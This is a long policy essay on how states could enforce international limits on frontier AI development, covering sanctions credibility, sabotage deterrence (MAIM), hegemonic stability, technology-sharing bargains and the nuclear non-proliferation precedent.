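Slow sanctions, such as restrictions on chip sales to non-members, could still encourage states to participate. They would do much less to stop a member that already had enough chips for a breakout. To stop a breakout, the other members would need a response that worked within months, such as restarting their own programs.

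The warship treaties suggest that states could verify a limit on building data centers more easily than a limit on what the centers are used for. A large data center takes many months to build and uses a great deal of electricity, so foreign governments have a good chance of noticing it. Once it is running, however, its owner can switch from permitted work to forbidden training without changing anything visible from outside.

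But a cap on all large data centers would also restrict useful civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma, because almost all technology has both military and civilian uses and states do not want to give up the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made land forces easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and trucks too.

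### Treaties that states expect to keep

Downs and colleagues' warning about easy treaties applies to this record too. Raustiala (2010) observes in *Information and International Agreements* that states enter agreements cautiously and often negotiate treaties that mostly preserve the status quo. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 is an extreme case. Barrett points out that nearly every country belongs to it and all of them comply, but it does not require them to reduce emissions.

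Suppose states could negotiate 50 easy treaties and 50 hard ones, and would keep 95 percent of the easy ones but only 30 percent of the hard ones. If they sign 45 of the easy treaties and 5 of the hard ones, they will keep about 89 percent of the treaties they sign. That figure would greatly overstate the chance that they would keep a hard treaty. An AI limit strict enough to change developers' plans would be one of the hard ones.

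Koremenos's sample has the same limitation because it contains only agreements that states reached. If talks collapsed because some governments demanded punishment clauses that others refused to accept, the failure would not appear in the data.

Selection can also make enforcement look less useful than it is. States tend to write punishments into agreements that they expect members to be tempted to break. Even if members violated those agreements more often than other agreements, the punishments might still have reduced violations.

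Comparing how different treaties handled the same substance reduces the problem. Kyoto covered hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial greenhouse gases, along with carbon dioxide and other gases, and set no limits for developing countries. In 2015, Barrett predicted that adding hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol would work because that treaty had an effective trade restriction. The next year, its members agreed to phase them down in both rich and poor countries. This suggests that the treaty's design mattered, although states may also have agreed because companies already had substitutes to sell.

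## Whether threats to punish a defecting state are believable

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because outsiders expected its members to carry it out. A threat is credible if, after finding a breach, the punishers would do better to punish it than to ignore it. Many threats between governments fail this test, so a treaty can list severe penalties without deterring anyone.

### Why punishers back down

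Suppose eleven states have agreed to an AI limit and one breaks it. If nobody stops its project, each of the other ten will suffer a harm of 10. Sanctions would have a 30 percent chance of stopping the project, but each of the ten would lose 2 by imposing them. Each would avoid an expected harm of 3 in return, so the group does better by imposing them. Harsher sanctions might have a 40 percent chance of success, but each state would lose 5 and avoid an expected harm of only 4, so the violator has no reason to believe a threat to impose them.

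Free riding weakens even the milder threat, as in the earlier 20-state example. If each state that takes part raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points, it gains only 0.3 for itself and gives up 2.

Sanctions can also divide the countries that impose them, because they hurt some more than others. The Kyoto Protocol allowed its members to suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Barrett points out that excluding a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt the countries that buy them, while excluding a large buyer would hurt the sellers. Similarly, under a ban on chip sales to a major AI power, chipmaking countries would lose a customer, while other buyers might pay less for chips.

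Punishers may also be tempted to forgive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both states may threaten to race forever if either breaks a mutual pause. But after a breach, racing gives each state 2 per period, while returning to the pause would give each 3. A violator that expects its rival to agree to return gets 4 when it cheats and 3 afterwards, which is better than the 3 per period it would get by never cheating.

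One solution is for the violator to pause for a period while its rival races. The rival gets 4 in that period, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. The violator gains 1 by cheating and then loses 2 during the punishment, which deters it if the discount factor is at least 0.5. With AI, however, the violator would have to pause while its rival took the lead, and the punishment would involve dangerous development.

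Some punishments need the consent of the violator or its friends. For example, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and the United States and China are both permanent members.

### A successful defector may be out of reach

A country that breaks a trade agreement can be punished for as long as it trades, but a state that completed an AI breakout might be able to disarm its rivals or ignore their sanctions. If so, a state deciding whether to defect would weigh only the penalties it expected to face before it succeeded.

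Suppose a breakout takes 12 months and is worth 5 to the violator, and sanctions cost it 0.5 a month. Ten years of sanctions would cost 60, far more than the breakout is worth. But if a successful breakout ends the sanctions, they must begin within two months to cost the violator as much as it gains. If other states need six months to discover the breach and agree on a response, the sanctions cost it only 3 in total.

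This problem is smaller for a response that might stop the project. A 60 percent chance of stopping it would cut the expected value of the breakout from 5 to 2, even if the response did the violator no other harm.

The difficulty is more serious the more power the winner gets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a small lead may not bring domination, partly because rivals could steal the leading system's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A winner that still needed to trade with other countries and had to fear their weapons would also have to worry about being punished later.

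### How often sanctions work

The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied economic sanctions between 1900 and 1990 and judged that 34 percent succeeded. For sanctions that began after 1973, the figure was 24 percent. The political scientist Robert Pape thought they had counted too many successes. He accepted only 5 of their 40, mainly because he thought that in many of the others military force had settled the dispute or the target had never conceded.

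Both counts cover only sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss threats that worked without being carried out. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this omission hides most of the effect of sanctions on nuclear proliferation. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against would-be nuclear powers credible. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop programs already running but have deterred other states from starting them.

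Suppose, for example, that 20 states are tempted to build nuclear weapons, and 16 drop the idea because they depend on American trade and protection. The other four go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. The observed success rate of sanctions is 25 percent, although the sanctions policy prevented 17 of the 20 programs.

Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in an ISSF roundtable, also found the emphasis on American sanctions convincing. But Miller's measure of vulnerability includes dependence on the United States for security as well as trade. An ally that feared losing American protection faced a much heavier threat than a trade embargo alone.

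These findings suggest that threats of sanctions are more likely to deter third countries than the leaders in AI. A country that depends on foreign chips and has no frontier program resembles the states that Miller thinks sanctions deterred. The United States and China already have advanced AI industries and depend less on any one partner, so threatening them with sanctions looks more like trying to stop a program that is already running.

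Governments also choose whom to punish. Kaplow (2015) argues that they look at a violator's other treaty memberships, which reveal its attitude to nonproliferation and suggest how likely punishment is to work. If the same happened with AI, a state with a good record might expect leniency and receive it.

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller observes that for a threat of sanctions to work, a government must also believe it will escape them if it behaves well. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 war, but the sanctions remained. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's programs in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow him. Miller recommends faster and more useful sanctions relief, and more consultation with Congress so that a later government is less likely to undo a deal.

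### North Korea and Iran

North Korea comes closest to a successful breakout. According to CNAS, a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium program for eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, and the United States then abandoned the deal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Two decades of UN sanctions have not stopped it from building more. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for up to 90 (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026).

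North Korea's nuclear warheads make attacking it very dangerous, but they have not freed it from sanctions, and it remains poor and isolated. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI might escape both attack and sanctions.

Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 although the evidence showed that Iran was complying, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running.

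The attack also ended most of the monitoring. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the bombed sites, and the inspectors do not know what happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This uranium is a short technical step from weapons grade, and would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should normally check such material every month. They also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran first told them about just before the attack.

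Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and that nuclear facilities were among the places hit. Iran says it will not discuss monitoring while the American president threatens more attacks.

An attack on an AI project could leave a similar gap. Bombs might destroy a data center, but its owner could have copies of the model elsewhere, and copying software is much easier than moving uranium. The attacker would have slowed the project but lost whatever access it had through inspectors. Unlike Iran, the leading AI powers could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

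### Taking away the veto

Governments have long hoped to make punishment automatic. In 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

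The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up the veto, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the Council, and it would have had to stop its own program while the United States temporarily kept its weapons.

Dean Acheson, an American official who had led the work on an earlier version, thought the punishment clause added nothing, because punishing a great power that broke the agreement would mean war whatever the voting rules. Removing a veto stops a violator from blocking a decision to punish, but it does not make punishment worthwhile for the states that have to carry it out.

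The 2015 Iran deal made it harder to block the return of sanctions. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, explains that any party could report a serious breach to the Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions came back. This "snapback" procedure allowed a single veto to restore sanctions, although one veto can normally stop the Council from imposing them.

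Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025 and maintain that the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid, partly because the three countries had not completed the nuclear deal's procedure for settling disputes. Sedehi points out that the committee in charge of the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from adding names to the sanctions list or dealing with violations. Other countries can also cite the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

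In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have let UN experts keep monitoring the restored sanctions (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the resolution.

The same thing had already happened with North Korea. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia's veto ended the work of the experts who assessed the sanctions. Daily Sabah (2024) reports that 13 Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and that Western governments accused Russia of hiding its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Russia had once voted for the sanctions, but its interests had changed.

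States that agree to limit AI could make the penalty automatic by writing it into their national laws. For example, they could agree that licenses to export chips expire every three months unless inspectors certify that the buyer is complying. A violator would then lose its chip imports without any government having to decide to punish it. A government could still repeal its law, but it would have to do so openly, which would give the other members some warning.

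### Four responses to an AI breach

States that discovered a breach of an AI limit could restart their own programs, cut off trade and chips, sabotage or attack the violator's project, or exclude the violator from benefits that members share.

| Response | Who pays | How fast it works | Could it start a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | Everyone, because the danger returns | Within months, if others discover the breach in time | Yes, if racing makes one side fear defeat |
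| Economic and chip sanctions | The violator, and the firms and countries that trade with it | Months to years | Unlikely at first, though it could start a trade war |
| Sabotage or attack | The target, and the attacker if the target retaliates | Immediately for a missile strike, less predictably for covert sabotage | Yes, especially after an open attack |
| Exclusion from shared benefits | Mostly the violator | At once for online services, slowly for other benefits | Unlikely |

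A state can punish a defector by resuming the race, which needs no coalition or vote and protects the punisher from falling further behind. But as Gan's model shows, the threat is credible only if racing would be better for the punisher than continuing to wait. It is also poorly suited to small violations, since few governments would restart a global race because a small country ran one forbidden experiment. A violator could exploit this by committing breaches that are each too small to provoke the others.

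States can more easily match sanctions to the size of a breach. Cutting off a violator's chip supply would stop it from adding more chips but would not disable the ones it already had. The cutoff could give other states more time to respond, even if it did not stop the breakout.

Trade sanctions also need to look legitimate. Barrett warns that if countries think an agreement is unfair, using blunt trade restrictions to enforce it may only provoke retaliation. Countries with no say in an AI limit might see a chip embargo as an attempt to keep them poor.

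Exclusion is cheap for the punishers and therefore easy to believe. Members might share permitted AI models, medical discoveries or computing power, and withdraw them from a state that cheats. Civilian nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programs are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. One of the two reasons is that such programs make them more vulnerable to sanctions. (The other is that the programs attract monitoring.)

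A state that relied on shared AI services would also have more to lose, but the benefits would have to be large to deter it. If they are worth 0.5 a year to a state that expects a year-long breakout to bring it 5, losing them during the breakout would hardly affect its decision. Exclusion is therefore better suited to deterring states that would gain little by racing, including many that would only consider hosting somebody else's project.

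### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains AI powers, or soon will. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state to treat a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. They conclude that rivals will disable such a project before it succeeds, and that a state that expects this has no reason to try. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

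Their ladder of escalation begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it, since an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

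Unlike sanctions, sabotage can stop a project before it succeeds, and one capable rival can carry it out alone. Whether the threat is credible depends on the risk of war. Suppose a rival's breakout would cost a state 10 and a war would cost it 20:

| Response | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of war | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost of war | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 60% | 10% | 6 | 2 | Yes |
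| Missile strike | 90% | 50% | 9 | 10 | No |

If the state thought a breakout was as bad as war, the missile strike would prevent an expected harm of 18 and become credible. If it thought the rival's project had only a 30 percent chance of succeeding without interference, even the cyberattack would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected harm of only 1.8. The threat is therefore most credible when a project is clearly close to success, which is also when the state has the least time to carry it out.

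David Abecassis, and separately Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argued in 2025 that the line at which states would attack a rival's AI project is unclear, and that rivals may not see a project cross it. A missile launch is easier to recognize than the point at which AI systems begin to run AI research themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI governance, similarly says that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it.

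Hendrycks and colleagues propose rules for maintaining the standoff that address the danger of misjudgment. States should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and place large data centers far from cities. They should also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model. These precautions are sensible, but they require much of the negotiation and verification that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

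A second criticism is that sabotage may only delay a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on a few large data centers, so developers may eventually be able to build dangerous systems without large data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff is temporary and hope that states will use it to build up verification. History suggests caution about expecting even a long delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. Germany never got the bomb, but North Korea did, and Iran's program survived and was later bombed.

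The most serious criticism concerns escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect major AI projects to become better protected, perhaps by using AI to find and fix security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government could also attack a site because it wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden system there. They acknowledge that an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war too, and do not decide whether the race or the standoff is riskier. They think a standoff might give researchers more time for safety work, but might also encourage states to build AI systems that are designed to defeat an enemy and could be harder to control.

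The threat of covert sabotage is believable, since states have carried it out before and can deny it afterwards. Sabotage could delay a breakout after inspectors discover it. The threat of a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's data center is much less believable, and much more dangerous if a government carries it out to show it was serious. An AI limit that depended on such strikes would add a risk of war to the risks it was meant to reduce.

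### From verifying to enforcing

*Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which only provides information, from enforcement, which makes breaking an agreement less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcing an AI limit would require very strong penalties, possibly even for small violations, and that few concrete proposals for such penalties exist.

They revise the payoffs of a race in steps. They intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, but the numbers also illustrate when a penalty is necessary:

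| Assumption | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing is right | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. A penalty above 2 in the first row, or above 1 in the second, makes pausing better whatever the rival does. In the third row, a state gains nothing by betraying a rival that pauses, but any doubt that the rival will pause makes racing the better choice. A penalty of 1 would remove that problem. The last row is an assurance game, in which a state does better to pause, even without a penalty, if it believes the chance that its rival will pause is above one-third.

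The final step is the least secure because it assumes that cooperation will work, and raises the value of a mutual pause on that basis. Governments that doubted an agreement could be enforced might place themselves in one of the earlier rows.

The threat to resume the race is believable in an assurance game, because a state whose rival races is better off racing too. Two such states usually need no other threat, because neither wants to provoke this one. The threat is also believable in a prisoner's dilemma, but there it deters only if the response comes before the violator has gained too much. States with a short response window therefore also need a way to slow a breakout, such as a chip embargo or covert sabotage.

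In a game of chicken, a threat to resume the race is not believable, because carrying it out would hurt the punishers more than giving in. States would instead need penalties that do little harm to the punishers, such as exclusion from shared benefits, and these may be too weak to deter a state that expects to win the race. In a tipping game, states can rely on trade restrictions, and in a pure coordination problem they need no threat.

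## Whether one or two powers could supply restraint for everyone

A state that gains enough from restraint will hold back without any threat. If one or two powers were in that position, their restraint might make every country safer, whatever the rest did.

In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. In the earlier 20-state example, no state restrained itself, because it would lose 10 by doing so and get back only 3. A state that got back 12, perhaps because it had far more to protect, would restrain itself even if the other 19 did nothing. In what Olson called an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice who contributes. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination.

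The test is therefore whether one state's own gain exceeds the whole cost. The University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances* applies it to two countries that face a common threat. Removing the threat is worth *B* to each and costs *C* in total, which they split if both act:

| | Country 2 acts | Country 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 acts | *B* − *C*/2, *B* − *C*/2 | *B* − *C*, *B* |
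| Country 1 does nothing | *B*, *B* − *C* | 0, 0 |

If *B* is 3 and *C* is 4, a country that acts alone loses 1, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If *B* is 5 instead, a country that acts alone gains 1, and the group is privileged. But each country would rather get 5 by leaving the job to the other, so the game is chicken. Olson thought that members of a privileged group were unlikely to wait for each other forever, but in an AI race even a short wait could be dangerous.

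### Why small allies contribute little

In 1965, the research organization RAND asked Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser for an argument that would persuade America's NATO allies to spend more on defense. Zeckhauser (2015) recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that the two disappointed their superiors by finding that the allies were behaving just as one should expect.

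Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explain why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, using two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In their example, a unit of defense costs 5. Big Atlantis values the first unit at 18 and each further unit at 2 less, while Little Atlantis values each unit half as much. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy seven units and Little Atlantis up to five. As allies, both benefit from whatever either buys. Big Atlantis still buys seven, and Little Atlantis then buys none, because an eighth unit is worth only 2 to it. That unit would be worth 6 to the two countries together, more than it costs, but neither will pay for it, so the alliance also ends up with too little defense.

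Actual spending was less lopsided but followed a similar pattern. In 1964, the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defense, compared with 5.5 percent in Germany, 3.3 percent in Denmark and 1.7 percent in Luxembourg. Portugal spent 7.7 percent, which Zeckhauser attributes to its colonies. Olson and Zeckhauser expect the imbalance to disappear in an all-out war. Britain, for example, kept up its own effort in the Second World War as American help grew. Small countries might likewise do more about AI if they thought a catastrophe was close.

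The same logic can apply to restraint. Zeckhauser notes that when the oil exporters' cartel OPEC cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to cut disproportionately. Its cuts helped because every barrel left in the ground supported the price. A pause by one AI power may not reduce the danger in the same way.

### Whether the world needs a hegemon

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied similar reasoning to the world economy in a 1973 book on the Great Depression. According to Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he blamed the depth of the Depression on the lack of a hegemon, a state with dominant power over others. A hegemon could have kept its markets open to struggling exporters, lent abroad during the slump, and rescued banks in a panic. Britain no longer had the means to do this,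 and the United States was not yet willing.

Political scientists developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa writes that the theory treated free trade as a public good whose reliable supply depended on power being distributed as it is in a privileged group.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objects that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. If a few of them can, the decline of a hegemon may improve the outcome. Suppose a dominant state gets 12 from each act of restraint and loses 10 by restraining itself. It restrains itself, and no other state does. Now suppose it declines and a second power rises, so that each gets 6 from each act. Neither would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 4. But if both do, each gains 12 − 10 = 2, and the rest of the world benefits from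 two acts of restraint instead of one. Each could get 6 by free riding until the other reacted, so both must value future gains enough to keep cooperating. If one betrayal would end their cooperation permanently, a discount factor of two-thirds is sufficient.

Snidal also distinguishes a benevolent hegemon, which provides the good itself, from a coercive one, which can force others to contribute. A coercive hegemon might supply order but still leave weaker states with a bad bargain.

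The historical evidence for the theory is weak. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, report mixed results from studies of trade and consider the theory largely discredited. In their model, a leading state decides how much to demand of its partners. A very powerful leader forms a small coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a weaker leader forms a larger one whose members contribute less. A small, demanding coalition would be better for an AI limit, provided it included every state able to build a dangerous system.

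### A pause is hard to supply alone

Safety research can pass Olson's test. If a leading state can spend 1 unit on a method that reduces its expected harm from its own systems by 3 units, it gains even if it pays the whole cost. It can then give the method to everyone else.

A pause usually fails the test. In the extended RAND model, a state facing a rival that is racing will pause only if the harm added by a second racer exceeds the state's own gain from racing. Among the earlier examples, this was true only in chicken, and even there the rival's project would continue.

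Having more at stake does not give a great power more reason to pause if one project is as dangerous as two. Big Atlantis buys defense because its own spending protects it. A great power that would lose 200 instead of 2 if a rival's project failed faces that loss whether or not it pauses. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could still act as a privileged group by setting and enforcing standards that serve their own interests, but warn that uncoordinated action might intensify the race.

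A leader that wants everyone to show restraint therefore has to change what its followers do. It can try to lead by example, coerce them, or offer them money or technology.

Setting an example by pausing works if the follower is racing only because the leader is. In that model's assurance game, a follower that sees the leader pause gets a payoff of 6 by pausing too and 5.6 by racing. If the leader has misjudged the follower, the leader gets 2.4 instead of the 4 it would get from a mutual race. The leader could limit this risk by promising a pause shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, which was 12 months at the start of Gan's main example. But if the follower keeps racing, the leader may have no response except to race again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that when a few members of a group supply a public good, they cannot punish free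 riders by withholding it without harming themselves.

Coercion can work even in the model's prisoner's dilemma, where a penalty above 0.6 makes the follower pause. The leader gains 2 when both pause instead of racing, so it could give up as much as 2 to impose the penalty without ending up worse off. But coercion does not restrain the leader, which gets 6.6 by racing and 6 by pausing once the follower has paused. A dominant power can therefore restrain other countries more easily than itself.

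Payment has a similar weakness. A payment of 0.7 would also persuade the follower to pause if the leader paused too, and the leader could easily afford it. But the follower would have to trust the leader to keep paying and not to race once the follower had fallen behind.

### Sharing technology to keep a laggard out

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader compensate the other state with discoveries instead of money. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Discoveries bring ordinary benefits, and any one may be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.

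Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. After the final discovery, the leader has won and shares nothing. If either side breaks the deal before then, both go back to racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, while the leader is certain to win and no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents.

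Whether both sides accept depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI, which then brings the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4. The two states' preferences are:

| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
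| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Willing to share |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers to race |

A deal is possible only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is close behind thinks it can win, and a leader that is far ahead does not need to offer its rival anything to stop racing. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing were 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would fear a race less and would refuse to share at any gap.

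The Goldilocks effect disappears if ordinary discoveries are worth little. A laggard that is far enough behind then drops out without being offered anything. If accidents would do enough damage, the leader may also keep sharing no matter how far ahead it is, to prevent the laggard from causing them.

Paying a laggard not to race can fail where sharing technology with it would work, because a laggard that receives only money falls further behind each year. Eventually it could no longer race effectively, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing while it still can, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal fails at each earlier stage too. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race. Renting out access to AI models would probably have the same weakness as money, because the leader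 could cut off access and leave the laggard no better able to compete.

Some of these deals can work without verification. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still prefer not to, because it would have to fund the research and risk an accident that would expose it, while if it complies, the leader shares discoveries for free. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on each of several fixed dates. Both deals work only for some values of the benefits and risks. The laggard is most tempted to cheat when transformative AI seems near, which is also when cheating would matter most.

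The deal also restrains only the laggard. The leader goes on to build transformative AI, and the model leaves out the chance that this system escapes control. If the two projects share a flaw, stopping one lowers the risk only to the extent that the leader takes more care without a rival.

Technology sharing would be harder to combine with a mutual pause. A leader that had stopped making discoveries would narrow its lead each time it shared one, making it easier for the laggard to break out. It could instead share medical or industrial applications that revealed little about how to build more capable systems.

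### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both gained from preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966, they had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology to states that did not already have it.

Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Their objections mattered because American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers revised their draft from the second half of 1967, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology and required that inspections not hamper their economic development. Some states also received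 security guarantees. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to make their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, which gave states another reason to accept the bargain.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with part of this restraint, and the case fits their model well. The states closest to a bomb had the most bargaining power, while most of the others were far enough behind to find civilian help attractive. But protection by nuclear-armed allies may explain much of the restraint. Swango, a historian they cite, denies that the treaty traded technology for restraint, since the United States had not committed to helping members and also helped some non-members. Some studies find that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons,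 although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

The two superpowers did much less to restrain themselves. The treaty called for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons eventually but set no date. Both kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles for most of the Cold War, and they did not sign a treaty reducing each side to about 6,000 deployed weapons until 1991.

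Their control over other countries was also incomplete, since four states outside the original five now have nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived those four failures, but it might not survive even one failure to restrain AI if AI safety is a weakest-link problem.

### How many powers matter now

Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as nuclear technology was in the 1960s. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, though it calls the American lead fragile. The United States has about 75 percent of AI computing power and China 15 percent, according to a chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. The writer Dror Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models in a database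 from the research group Epoch AI.

Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That gives governments with influence over TSMC a means of coercion, though the Chinese company Huawei supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI computing power.

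These figures suggest that a pact between the United States and China, which held talks on AI in 2026, would cover nearly every current frontier project. But others might still pose a risk. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a country with a modest share could build a serious project by diverting chips from other uses.

Followers may also catch up without matching the leader's computing power, as Dasdan's example of DeepSeek suggests. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run and modify it, so the two powers would have to control what their companies publish as well as what they train.

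A follower that keeps up with the leader's released models might not be able to overtake a paused leader, because followers learn from the leader's work and the leader's unreleased models may be further ahead. But a close follower makes leading by example risky. It may also turn down the deal that Stafford and Trager propose, because it still hopes to win. They measure the gap in discoveries rather than months, so their model doesn't show how many months' lead would be enough for a deal.

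The two powers' inequality could also make it hard to agree on a cap. Zeckhauser imagines four farmers who each graze four sheep on a common that can feed only 12. They can easily settle on three sheep each. But if one farmer has a few ordinary sheep, another has a larger breed and a third has an elephant, each proposes a rule that favors their own animals, and the common collapses. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15. Each government could call the rule it prefers equal treatment. If both cut by half, the United States keeps its five-to-one advantage. If both accept a ceiling of 15, the United States gives up 80 percent of its computing power and China gives up nothing.

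### Countries with no say

A pact between two powers would affect many countries that had no part in writing it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and countries that mostly use it can leave global cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. They also warn that safety requirements could hinder poverty reduction and prolong old inequalities.

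This objection is practical as well as moral. The two powers would need other governments to control chip exports and refuse to host forbidden data centers. Governments that saw the limit as a way to keep them behind would have little reason to help.

Defenders of a two-power pact can reply that other countries have no say in the race either. If the United States and China stopped their most dangerous projects, they would reduce a risk they now impose on everyone. Most countries have no frontier project to give up, so they would lose little at first from the limit.

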